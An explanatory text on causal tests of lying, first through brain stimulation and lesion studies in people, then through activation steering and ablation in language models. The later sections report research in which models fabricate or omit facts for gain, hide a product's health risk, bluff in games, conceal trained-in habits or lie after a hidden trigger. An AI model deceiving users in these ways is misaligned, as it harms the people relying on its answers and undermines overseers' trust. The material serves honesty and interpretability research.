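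In people, researchers can interfere with a brain area by stimulating it through the skull. *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?* did this at one frontal site. Interfering with a single site can provide at most half of a double dissociation. The other half requires a second site where the same kind of interference impairs a companion behaviour but not lying.

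## Stimulation and lesion studies of lying in people

A brain area that is more active during lies might help to produce them, but it might also help people resist the temptation to lie, or respond to something else about the situation. Brain scans cannot distinguish these because they record activity without changing it. Researchers can change the activity by stimulating the brain through the skull, or they can study people who have lost part of the area to injury or disease. If lying changes as a result, the area has some influence on lying. To find out whether that influence is specific to lying, researchers also have to check whether honest behaviour changes.

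### What the controls rule out

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between two electrodes, often for about 20 minutes. Neurons generally become easier to excite near the positive electrode (the anode) and harder to excite near the negative one (the cathode). In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that induce a current in the brain. A single pulse can briefly disrupt processing, and a train of pulses can raise or lower activity for some time afterwards. Levasseur-Moreau, Brunelin and Fecteau (2013), in *Non-invasive brain stimulation can induce paradoxical facilitation*, use the term "virtual lesion" for a temporary deficit caused in this way.

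Researchers can assign stimulation at random, so the people who receive it should not differ systematically from those who don't. They can't do this with natural lesions, so patients may differ from healthy volunteers in age, health or mood. An injury also rarely stays within the area of interest.

Participants who feel a current on their scalp may change their behaviour because they expect it to affect them. Sham stimulation controls for this by switching the current off after a few seconds, once participants have felt it start. Fecteau, Boggio and colleagues (2013), in *Modulation of Untruthful Responses with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, asked participants afterwards whether they had received real or sham stimulation, and all of them believed it was real.

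Comparison with sham stimulation does not rule out that 20 minutes of current anywhere on the head would have the same effect, for instance by making people tired or uncomfortable. Researchers can test for this with an active control site, where participants get the same current over an area that should not matter for lying.

A control task is the only one of these checks that bears directly on specificity. Researchers stimulate the same site but measure a behaviour that involves a suspected confound and no deception. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green, which requires them to suppress a habitual response, as lying often does. If stimulation affects lying and the Stroop task equally, the site probably contributes to self-control in general.

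It also matters whether researchers measure willingness, skill, or speed. Willingness is how often people lie when they are free to be honest, skill is how well they convince others, and speed is how quickly they produce a lie, usually compared with a true answer. A reformed con artist might be skilled and quick but unwilling, so an effect on one of these measures is little evidence of an effect on the other two.

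### Willingness to lie

Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, gave 145 people an opportunity to cheat at dice. Neuroscience News' *Brain Stimulation Influences Honest Behavior* (2017) describes the rules. Each roll had a 50% chance of winning 9 Swiss francs, up to a total of 90, and participants entered their own results anonymously. The researchers could not identify individual lies, but they could estimate how common lies were. If people report all their wins and misreport a fraction c of their losses as wins, the share of rolls that they report as wins is:

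r = ½ + ½c, so c = 2r − 1

According to Chicago Booth Review's *Can Brain Stimulation Make Someone More Honest?* (2017), the sham group reported wins on 68% of rolls, which means they misreported about 37% of their losses. Other participants received stimulation meant to increase activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), an area in the upper side of the frontal lobe involved in self-control. They reported wins on 58% of rolls, which means they misreported about 15% of their losses.

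The researchers checked several other explanations. Stimulation did not change participants' impulsivity, willingness to take risks or mood, and it did not seem to make them care less about money or disapprove more of cheating. In a follow-up experiment, stimulation no longer reduced cheating when participants rolled the die to win money for someone else.

The follow-up result is evidence against a process specific to lying, because a false report is just as false when another person gets the money. Maréchal and colleagues think the area helps people resolve conflicts between honesty and their own gain. In an interview for PsyPost's *Non-invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior*, Cohn said only people who felt a moral conflict responded to the stimulation.

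A study of brain damage supports the same conclusion. In *Damage to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affects tradeoffs between honesty and self-interest*, Zhu and colleagues (2014) studied patients with DLPFC lesions. The patients played a signalling game, in which the selfish choice required a false message, and a game without messages, in which they could be selfish without lying. Concerns about honesty influenced the patients' choices less than the choices of people without such damage, but the patients chose normally in the game without messages.

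This is one of the few studies in which a closely matched honest behaviour stayed the same. If the damage had only made patients greedier, they should have been greedier in both games. But the damage may have weakened their respect for rules in general, including rules unrelated to deception, such as keeping a promise or waiting one's turn. The signalling game is also more complicated than the other game, so the damage could have affected behaviour in it more because it is harder. Finding a second group of patients who became greedier but cared as much about honesty as before would help to rule out this second explanation.

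In both studies, the DLPFC seems to support honesty rather than produce lies, although brain scans often show more activity there when people lie. Some of that activity may come from people trying to resist lying. A neural predictor could use this activity to detect lies quite well, but suppressing it might then make people lie more.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Gender Make a Difference in Deception?*, also found an effect on willingness to deceive. Their game was much like the deception game of Lee and colleagues. In 10 of the 12 rounds, the honest message would cost the sender money if the receiver followed it. In the other two, the same option was better for both players.

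The 90 senders were divided equally between sham stimulation and two kinds of real stimulation. One put the anode over the right DLPFC and the cathode over the left, and the other reversed them. In rounds with a conflict of interest, senders were honest 59% of the time with the anode on the right, compared with 44.7% in each of the other groups. Stimulation made little difference in the rounds without a conflict.

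The researchers conclude that stimulation increased honesty only when honesty cost the sender money, but the evidence that the effect was limited to those rounds is mixed. The effect on honest messages did not differ significantly between rounds with and without a conflict (P = 0.128), although the effect on the amount of money offered to the receiver did (P = 0.039). Senders in the sham group were already honest in about 92% of the rounds without a conflict, so stimulation had little room to increase honesty there. In the rounds with a conflict, the honest message was also the generous one, and the study had no task like Lee and colleagues' control game to separate honesty from generosity.

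Karton and Bachmann (2011) applied TMS to the prefrontal cortex while participants named the colours of objects, correctly or incorrectly as they chose, with no money at stake. Luber, Beynel and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Online Single Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Prefrontal and Parietal Cortices*, report that across experiments by Karton and Bachmann's group, the number of false answers depended on whether the left or right side was stimulated. Greed cannot explain this effect, because participants had nothing to gain. However, the false answers misled nobody, and the stimulation may only have changed how often people departed from the obvious answer.

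### How reliable are the effects on willingness?

Meta-analyses give reasons for caution about the right DLPFC. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?* pooled 37 stimulation studies of choices such as sharing money or returning a favour. On average, exciting the area made people less selfish and inhibiting it made them more selfish. However, there was strong evidence of publication bias, meaning studies with positive results were more likely to be published. After correction, the data favoured no effect over a real one by about four to one. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, which covers stimulation of several areas, found small effects and little sign of publication bias.

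Neither meta-analysis settles the question about lying, because generosity and honesty are different behaviours. If stimulating the right DLPFC has no effect on generosity, generosity is a less likely explanation for the cheating results. But those results would also be more likely to be false positives, because they come from similar methods and a similar literature.

Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation...*, cite a meta-analysis of prefrontal tDCS that included only four studies of deception. The average effect was −0.06 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Sánchez and colleagues point out that studies differ in the site, the strength of the current and the behaviour measured. An average near zero could therefore mean that stimulation has no effect, or that it has different effects in different studies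 which cancel out.

### When generosity changes too

The temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, helps people work out what others are thinking. A liar needs to do this, but so does someone deciding whether another person would find an offer fair.

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy and Unfairness*, analysed data from 92 people who divided money with a series of recipients. Participants privately learned the total, reported it truthfully or falsely, and then made an offer. For example, someone with 14 units could claim to have only 8 and offer 4, which would look like an even split. Recipients saw the reported total in half of the rounds and only the offer in the rest.

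When recipients would see the report, 74% of participants lied at least once after anodal stimulation, compared with 94% after sham and 97% after cathodal stimulation. Lies after anodal stimulation were also smaller on average. Participants in the anodal group lied in a smaller share of rounds too (54%, compared with 71% and 70%), but stimulation had no significant effect on this measure. When recipients would not see the report, stimulation did not significantly affect lying.

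But participants also offered a larger share of the money after anodal than after cathodal stimulation, whether or not recipients would see the report. Someone who intends to share fairly has no need to lie about the total. The stimulation may therefore have reduced lying by making people more considerate. Tang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation.

Soutschek and Mattes (2025), in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, found only five studies of this area and deception, with 166 participants, some of whom were judging other people's lies rather than telling their own. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.79). Stimulation had significant effects on moral judgements (0.35) and on sharing (0.44). The estimate for deception is similar to these but less precise, so the results don't show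 that the area affects moral judgements and sharing but not deception.

### Skill at lying

Some researchers tell participants when to lie and measure how convincing they are. Hu and colleagues (2021) describe a 2010 experiment by Karim and colleagues in which inhibiting prefrontal areas with cathodal stimulation made people lie faster and more skilfully.

Noguchi and Oizumi (2018), in *Electric stimulation of the right temporo-parietal junction induces a task-specific effect*, tested whether excitatory stimulation of the temporoparietal junction makes people better liars. Six participants acted out truthful and deceptive versions of three situations. They reacted to a real or imaginary electric shock, drank juice with or without vinegar, and argued for or against their own opinion on nuclear power or the death penalty. They earned extra money for fooling an inspector. Each participant had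 two sessions, one with stimulation of the temporoparietal junction and one with stimulation of the visual cortex as an active control.

Thirty-five observers then watched pairs of videos, one truthful and one deceptive, and guessed which was which. They were better at spotting false opinions when the actor's temporoparietal junction had been stimulated, but stimulation made no such difference for the shock or the vinegar. Noguchi and Oizumi suggest that stimulation made actors more uncomfortable about lying and that this showed in their performance.

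The large number of observers does not make up for having only six actors. Five of the six were easier to catch after stimulation of the temporoparietal junction. If stimulation had no effect and each actor was equally likely to become easier or harder to catch, at least five would become easier to catch 11% of the time (7/64). The test also doesn't show whether honest performances stayed the same. Observers chose between a true and a false statement by the same person, so they could have improved because the lies became less convincing or because the true statements became more convincing.

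### Speed of lying

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and many studies test whether stimulation changes this difference. Fecteau and colleagues divided 36 people into three groups of 12. One group had the anode over the right DLPFC and the cathode over the left, another had the reverse, and the third had sham stimulation. Participants gave true and false answers about what they had done that day and about films and shows they had seen. They had prepared and memorised some of the lies about films and shows, and made up others on the spot. The table shows how much longer lies took than true answers, in milliseconds.

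| Kind of lie | Sham | Anode right, cathode left | Anode left, cathode right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activities | 449 | 185 | 358 |
| Memorised lies | 166 | 10 | 6 |
| Lies made up on the spot | 143 | 80 | 25 |

The gap was smaller with real stimulation than with sham in every row. For daily activities, however, only the group with the anode on the right differed significantly from sham, and for lies made up on the spot, only the group with the anode on the left did. For memorised lies, both arrangements had nearly the same effect, even though they should change activity on each side of the brain in opposite directions. It is unclear what change in activity would explain this.

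The researchers also tested how quickly people could invent plausible excuses, such as a reason not to lend someone a computer. The groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.072), but each had only 12 people, so the test could easily have missed a general effect on producing verbal answers.

A smaller gap could also mean that true answers became slower rather than that lies became faster. Sánchez and colleagues found a similar effect on how reliably people followed an instruction to lie or tell the truth. They analysed 113 people who judged general-knowledge statements while remembering the last word of each. Participants received anodal or cathodal stimulation of the left or right inferior frontal cortex, or sham stimulation. Anodal stimulation on the right made people worse at telling the truth on request, as long as the memory task was within their capacity, but had no significant effect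 on their lying. A reader who saw only the difference between lying and truth-telling might have concluded that stimulation made lying easier.

Other results conflict on how stimulation affects the speed of lying. Luber and colleagues list one tDCS study in which stimulation slowed lies relative to true answers and three, including one by Fecteau and colleagues, in which it sped them up. The TMS study described earlier, which used the Sheffield lie test, found no effect on the difference between lying and telling the truth.

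Luber and colleagues used single TMS pulses, which allow much more precise timing. Fifteen people each held six playing cards and had to deny having three of them, supposedly to fool a computer. The researchers stimulated the left DLPFC, the right DLPFC or the middle of the parietal cortex at one of five moments after a card appeared. Only parietal pulses at 240 milliseconds slowed lies compared with true answers. The researchers had predicted an effect around that time, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they had also expected one in the DLPFC.

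The task required participants to remember which cards to deny, so the pulse may have disrupted their use of an arbitrary rule. To check, the researchers could ask people to press a different button for three of their cards, without mentioning deception. They acknowledge that their study lacks such a comparison.

Stimulation can also have different effects on how quickly and how willingly people lie. Gao and colleagues used the same right-anode arrangement as Fecteau and colleagues, with the same current for the same length of time. People lied less often in Gao's study, while in Fecteau's they took less time to begin a lie about daily activities. If both results are real, stimulation made lying easier but less attractive, so the DLPFC's effect on lying has no single direction.

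### Why stimulation cannot isolate a signal

Stimulating a brain site changes many signals at once. Even with perfect control tasks, a study could therefore show only that stimulating the site affects deception selectively, not that a particular signal there was responsible.

The electrodes in most of these tDCS studies measured 35 square centimetres, about the area of 390 voxels 3 millimetres wide. The current also flows through the tissue between the two electrodes. When the second electrode sits over the opposite side of the brain, as in the studies of Fecteau and Gao, stimulating either side could have caused the effect. Soutschek and Mattes note that electrical stimulation may be too imprecise to separate the front of the temporoparietal junction, involved in attention, from the back, involved in thinking about other people.

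TMS is more focused, but both methods can also affect distant areas connected to the target. Luber and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem when researchers stimulate first and test behaviour afterwards, because the effects have had time to spread. An active control site does not solve the problem, since it has different connections. Natural lesions can also affect distant areas, by cutting fibres that pass through the damaged area.

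The neural predictors described earlier add a further difficulty, because they depend on patterns across voxels. In the two-voxel example, the weights were (3, 1) before the correction for selfishness and (1, −1) after it. Suppose that stimulation raises the activity of both voxels by 2:

change in original score = 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8

change in corrected score = 1 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 0

Broad stimulation therefore changes the confounded signal but not the corrected one. In this example, it has the same effect on the voxels as an increase in selfishness, so any change in lying would probably come from the confound. If lying did not change, the corrected signal might still affect lying, because the stimulation did not alter that signal.

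Recording the signal before and after stimulation could reveal more, but most of these studies measured only behaviour. Karton and Bachmann's group is a partial exception because it measured the P300, an electrical brain response that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a significant stimulus. Luber and colleagues report that stimulation in the group's experiments abolished the P300 difference between lies and true answers. Stimulation can therefore change a signal that accompanies lying, but the P300 also responds to things that people merely recognise or find important, so it is a poor candidate for a deception-specific signal.

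## Steering and ablation in language models

Brain stimulation changes many patterns of activity at once, but researchers can change a single direction in a language model's activations because they can edit those activations while the model runs.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Let h be the activation vector for one token at one layer, and let v be a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

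h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If lies score higher than honest answers along v, a positive α pushes the model towards lying and a negative α pushes it away. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The score of an activation h along a direction v is the dot product v · h. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and a lie has the activation h = (5, 0), its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.

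- Steering with α = −2 gives (5, 0) − (1.2, 1.6) = (3.8, −1.6), which has a score of 1.
- Ablation gives (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which has a score of 0.

Suppose a lie has a score of 3 and an honest answer has a score of 1. Steering with α = −2 lowers both scores by 2, so the lie still scores 2 points higher. Ablation sets both scores to 0, so the direction no longer distinguishes the lie from the honest answer. Steering tests whether strengthening or weakening a signal changes behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the signal. But a score of 0 can be abnormal. If lies usually score 13 and honest answers 11, ablation puts the model in a state it never normally enters.

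Both operations also affect any direction that overlaps with v. The cosine between two directions measures their overlap. For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose role-play has the direction (1, 0), whose cosine with v is 0.6. Steering along v with α = −2 then lowers the role-play score from 5 to 3.8, so a fall in lying could come from the change in role-play. Researchers can prevent this by first subtracting from v its component along the role-play direction, much as Lee and colleagues did with selfishness in brain images.

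### What to measure

The main measure is how often the model lies when it has an incentive to. Some tasks make this easy to score. In one from *The Point of No Return*, the model advises an investor and can earn a higher commission by recommending an option that is worse for the investor, so its recommendation shows whose interest it served.

Four further measures help identify what the direction represents: honest answers about the same facts, falsehoods in fiction the user requested, compliance with harmless instructions, and general ability and coherence. The table shows the expected effects of subtracting a candidate direction.

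| What the direction carries | Lies under incentive | Honest answers, same facts | Falsehoods in fiction | Harmless instructions | Ability and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Saying false things | Fewer | Unchanged | Fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Role-play | Fewer, if told in character | Unchanged | Fewer | Unchanged, except requests to play a role | Unchanged |
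| Obedience | Fewer, if the prompt calls for them | Mostly unchanged | Fewer | Followed less often | Mostly unchanged |
| Knowledge of the facts | Fewer deliberate lies | Less accurate | Little change | Unchanged | Worse on factual questions |
| Nothing relevant, but the push damages the model | Fewer | Less accurate | Fewer | Followed less often | Worse |

As in the two-by-two design, researchers also need selfish but honest choices to rule out a direction for the pursuit of gain.

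Researchers can also test a direction by adding it instead of subtracting it. Adding a direction that controls deception should make an honest model tell plausible lies. If steering only damages the model, its answers should get worse whether researchers add or subtract the direction, and it is unlikely to produce convincing falsehoods.

### How strong a push, and compared with what

The same steering strength α can have a slight effect in one model and a drastic effect in another, because activation lengths differ between models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a first steering pilot had negligible or inconsistent effects across models. In the main experiment, the researchers set α as a multiple of the average activation length at the chosen layer.

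Steering vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* therefore adjusts the strength of each direction until they all change the model's predictions for neutral text equally. The researchers used this method to compare a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3 14B with 960 control directions.

The candidate direction moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 points. None of the 320 random directions moved it that far, but one in twenty moved it by at least 2.35 points, more than half as much. These random directions were almost perpendicular to the candidate, so a direction can change a behaviour considerably even when it is almost unrelated to the one being tested.

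Another 320 directions came from the candidate's own training pairs, with the two labels in each pair swapped at random. Four of these beat the candidate, but all four pointed largely the same way as it did, with cosines above 0.80, so they may have worked for the same reason. Across all 320, directions with a higher cosine to the candidate tended to have a larger effect (rank correlation 0.94).

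To show that a direction represents deception rather than role-play or obedience, researchers need to build directions for role-play and obedience and apply them at a matched strength. Outperforming random or label-swapped directions is not enough to show this.

The effect of random directions also depends on the model and the behaviour. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing models in random directions made some of them drift noticeably from Chinese towards English. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered models towards or away from correct answers, and a random direction changed one model's results by only 0.8 percentage points.

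### Swapping directions between instructed and spontaneous lies

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Josiah Luikham tested whether a direction from either spontaneous or instructed deception could control the other. Each prompt gave Llama 3.1 70B a role and a fact, then a user asked about the fact. Instructed prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit information. Spontaneous prompts gave it a motive to deceive but no instruction. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and knows that a failed guard led to an injury, but reporting it will bring heavy fines.

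A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission. Luikham labelled 120 answers by hand and agreed with this model on whether an answer was deceptive in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission.

Luikham obtained each direction by subtracting the average activation for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, measured over the response tokens at layer 35, had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 expected by chance. They therefore overlap substantially but are far from identical.

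Probes transferred better from spontaneous deception to instructed deception (balanced accuracy 0.980) than the other way round (0.893). For steering, however, the instructed directions mostly worked better. The table gives average deception scores after adding or subtracting each direction at strength 1.

| Prompt | Unsteered | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
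|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Motive to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Told to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | – | 37.8 | – |
| Told to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | – | 40.2 | – |
| Told to be honest (fabrication score) | 0.0 | – | 78.3 | – | 22.4 |
| Told to be honest (omission score) | 1.1 | – | 82.1 | – | 80.9 |

The instructed direction is much better than the spontaneous direction at controlling fabrication. The results for omission are mixed, and the spontaneous direction does slightly better when the model has a motive to omit.

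Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe has to learn something more general, while instructed deception is more explicit and yields a direction with a stronger effect. Alternatively, the instructed direction may partly encode the instruction itself. Adding it would then be like telling the model to deceive, which would explain why it steers well but is less useful for detecting lies that nobody asked for.

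The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so steering could not lower the average much. Luikham therefore looked only at scenarios where the unsteered model fabricated. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest. Subtracting a random direction made 35% honest on average, across six random directions. The first two percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the sample was small, but both are far above the average for random directions.

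The 35% probably results from how the scenarios were chosen. The model fabricated in all of them before steering but rarely fabricates in general, so almost any change to its computation is likely to produce a more typical, honest answer. Random directions had no consistent effect across the full set, with average fabrication scores ranging from 4.1 to 10.5, compared with 6.2 without steering. Without the random directions, a researcher might have attributed all the flips to the deception direction.

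The random directions also disturbed the model less. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 4.81 without steering. It rose to about 5.2 with random directions, but to 7.28 with the instructed fabrication direction and 8.11 with the spontaneous one. A fairer comparison would strengthen the random steering until it raised perplexity as much. Still, the answers remained coherent, so garbled text cannot explain the switch to honest answers.

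Stronger steering can damage a model's answers in ways that look like deception. When Luikham subtracted one spontaneous omission direction at strength 1.5, the omission score rose from 49.7 to 75.4, although subtraction should have lowered it. Coherence fell from 100 to 56. A garbled answer also leaves out the relevant facts, which can raise the omission score.

The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. But a probe at that token barely detected spontaneous deception (balanced accuracy 0.530), and the instructed and spontaneous directions from it were almost perpendicular at layer 35 (cosines of 0.052 and 0.008). The overlap of about 0.5 comes from the response tokens, so it does not by itself explain why steering transferred so well. However, the steering took place at layers 19 to 32, where the overlap may be different.

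Luikham did not test the directions on requested fiction, harmless instructions or selfish honesty, so it remains open whether they are specific to deception.

### Switching off attention heads

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the parts that Llama 3.1 8B needs to lie. They told the model to lie in reply to simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and set the output of different parts to zero.

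Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. In one experiment, researchers switched off the feed-forward parts of a model at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, and the model often told the truth despite being instructed to lie. The same change had little effect when the model was supposed to tell the truth. This is only a single dissociation, so the change may have affected lying more because lying is the harder task.

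The researchers then searched the model's 1,024 attention heads. They found the head whose removal reduced lying most, kept it switched off, found the next most effective head, and so on. Switching off 12 heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model makes mistakes when it is trying to be honest.

General damage is an unlikely explanation. This test counts anything other than a correct answer as a lie, so a model that produced nonsense would appear to lie constantly. Instead, the model became more likely to answer correctly.

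It is harder to rule out that the heads carry the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues found that information flows from words such as "lie" in the prompt to the formatting tokens at around layers 11 and 12, and that blocking this flow also disrupts lying. If the instruction doesn't get through, the model will answer the question normally. To test this, researchers could switch off the same 12 heads and ask the model for something harmless, such as an answer in French. If it fails to follow that instruction too, the heads are probably not specific to lying.

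The researchers also steered the model with directions taken from 200 pairs of instructions to lie or tell the truth. At full strength, steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% under an instruction to lie, and steering towards lying lowered it to 0%. They tested the effect on unrelated tasks with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 61.3% without steering, 59.7% with steering towards honesty, and 57.1% with half-strength steering towards lying.

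Huan and colleagues take the small changes as a sign that the direction is specific to lying. The changes are evidence against general damage, but an exam contains little fiction or role-play, so a direction for either could produce similarly small changes. The researchers also suggest that lying may share neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking. They ran the exam only with the steering directions, so the results do not show what else the 12 heads do.

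Steering also worked when the model had a goal instead of an instruction to lie. In one example, it was selling a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. When a customer asked about sensitive skin, the unsteered model first assured them that only a tiny fraction of users had any problems, while the steered model disclosed the risk in its first answer. The idea that the direction represents obeying instructions to lie explains this result less fully, although the prompt still told the model to act as a salesperson.

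### One honesty direction, four sources of dishonesty

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a wider test of whether a single direction can make a model honest. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B respond in 50 scenarios, once under a well-intentioned system prompt and once under a malicious one. They trained a logistic regression to separate the two sets of activations and used its weights as an honesty direction. The table shows the direction's effect on four sources of dishonesty.

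| Source of dishonesty | Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to contradict a known fact | Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% |
| Bluffing in the game Among Us | Games won by the honest side | 49% | 95% |
| Training to hide a habit | Hidden habits that an investigating model discovered | about 40% | about 85% |
| Training on risky financial advice, which made the model misbehave more broadly | Honesty on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% |

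In Among Us, the researchers steered only the two impostors, who have to lie to win. In the last two settings, the direction they took from the original model still worked in retrained versions. Steering also raised honesty on MASK for a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

Most of the steered figures in the table come from a method that changes a token's activation only if it is on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary, moving it to a fixed point on the honest side. This made Llama much worse at everyday requests. A judging model chose the steered answers over the unsteered ones only about 9% of the time, whereas equal quality would give 50%.

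A gentler method moves each token in proportion to how far it is on the dishonest side. Its answers won about 42% of comparisons, and it raised honesty on MASK from 53.6% to 75.5%, about four fifths of the larger gain. Most of the effect on MASK therefore does not require severe damage. However, some of the gain could come from evasive replies, which MASK does not count as lies.

The same comparison matters for Among Us, where the honest side won 95% of games with the damaging method and 80% with the gentler one. The 80% is better evidence that honesty made the impostors lose, because impostors that play badly will lose whether or not they are honest.

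The direction probably represents more than honesty. After training on risky financial advice, 40.7% of the model's responses were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or ill-intentioned. Honesty steering lowered this to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with the other. The direction may partly represent ill will, since the malicious prompts differed from the well-intentioned ones in more than truthfulness. To separate dishonesty from ill will, researchers could steer one model that causes harm openly, without lying, and another that tells kind lies.

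### Directions that detect but do not control

A direction can detect a behaviour perfectly and still be useless for controlling it. Suppose honest answers have the activation (0, 0), lies have (2, 2), and the model's later layers use only the first number. The direction (0, 1) separates lies from honest answers, but steering along it changes only the second number, so the output stays the same. The direction (1, 0) detects lies equally well and also controls them, because steering along it changes the first number.

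Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detection and control when they asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and made-up ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished real places from made-up ones with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the difference between the average activations for the two groups made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

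A second detection direction, built from words that typically open a cautious answer, reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Its cosine with the direction for refusing to answer was only 0.12. The two detection directions were also nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.11), although both separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly. There are many ways to read the distinction from the activations, and a probe will not necessarily find the one that the model uses.

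A single direction detected whether the model would show another behaviour, putting unwanted formatting marks around its output, and adding that same direction removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions did so. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between a detection direction and a control direction does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable, so researchers have to test steering directly.

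*Rift* reports a similar gap for lies. A probe trained on one family of small models detected lies in two other families with an average AUROC of 0.93. But steering Qwen2.5 1.5B failed in both directions. Adding the difference between lies and honest answers never produced a specific, plausible falsehood on any of eight test facts, and subtracting it never restored the truth in eight attempts. At moderate strength, the model became uncertain, and at high strength it wrote the incoherent, fiction-like text described earlier.

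The two results concern different directions. The cross-family probe used the similarity of each activation to 48 reference prompts, so that it could compare models with different activation spaces, while the steering used a direction in Qwen's own activations. The lies also mostly came from prompts that set up a game of fiction, and the honest answers came from short, plain questions. If the steering direction represented fiction, that would explain why strong steering made the model sound like a story. Eight attempts are also few, since a method that worked 30% of the time would fail all eight about 6% of the time.

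In the same study, steering had some effect on the much smaller GPT-2, which the researcher had trained to lie after a trigger. Steering it towards honesty raised its average score over three runs from 7.7 to 10.0 correct answers out of 20.

### Making a model honest, or making it answer "1"

In the ally-and-rival game from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained on both kinds of trial read the secret bit perfectly from the final layer. Jayabahu also tried using probe directions to steer Gemma 2 9B at layer 32. In a model trained with rewards to lie to rivals, pushes of up to 8.6% of the typical activation length made none of its 1,000 answers truthful. Pushes of up to 1.35 times the typical length made at most two truthful.

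The direction trained only on ally trials predicted the truth much less accurately than the mixed-trained direction, but steering with it changed answers more. In Jayabahu's test of a model that lied on instruction, on trials where the secret bit was 1, steering with the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the mixed-trained direction moved it only between 37% and 52%.

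This does not show that either direction makes the model honest. When the secret bit was 0, the same model lied almost every time, whichever way Jayabahu pushed. In a harder version of the game, Qwen2.5 14B had to infer the bit. As the push along the ally-trained direction increased, truthful answers rose from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1, but fell from 18.6% to 11.4% when it was 0. A push towards the answer "1" would produce this pattern, whereas a push towards honesty should raise both rates.

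Strong steering at layer 24 of Gemma made the model give the same answer on every trial. It therefore told the truth on 100% of trials when the true answer was one bit and 0% when it was the other, and reversing the steering direction swapped the two. The overall rate of truth-telling would hide this, which is another reason to report results separately for each true answer.

### False denials that may not be lies

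Al Zami and colleagues ran a small steering test with their knowledge direction, which contrasts questions a model can answer with questions nobody can. They asked the model whether it knew the answers to questions about dangerous science. Subtracting the direction raised the share of denials from 0.05 to 0.70, although the model still gave the answers when asked for them. Random directions of the same size raised it by at most 0.10. Adding the direction had no usable effect, and denials about general knowledge did not change.

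The steered model's false denials of knowledge may not be lies. Subtracting the direction pushes the activations towards those for unanswerable questions. If the model uses this signal to judge what it knows, its denials may be sincere, even though the answer is still available elsewhere in its computation. The experiment is better evidence that the direction influences the model's reports about its knowledge than that it influences deception.

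Al Zami and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with their persona directions, using 27 scenarios that gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the extended persona direction lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means the model always revealed the fact. Two random directions had little effect. But the steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the researchers think the steering may work through speaking style. The arbitrary role contrasts from their detection tests would be a better comparison than random directions.

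### When changing the signal changes nothing

An intervention can fail to change behaviour even if the signal influences lying. The intervention may be too weak, or the behaviour may already be at its limit. For example, if a model already lies on every trial, adding a deception direction cannot make it lie more often.

How well a direction steers also depends on the layer and token used. Directions that completely controlled Gemma's answers at layer 24 did almost nothing at layer 40 of 42, perhaps because so little computation remained. In Luikham's experiments, directions from the response tokens worked well for detection but generally steered less effectively than those from the last prompt token.

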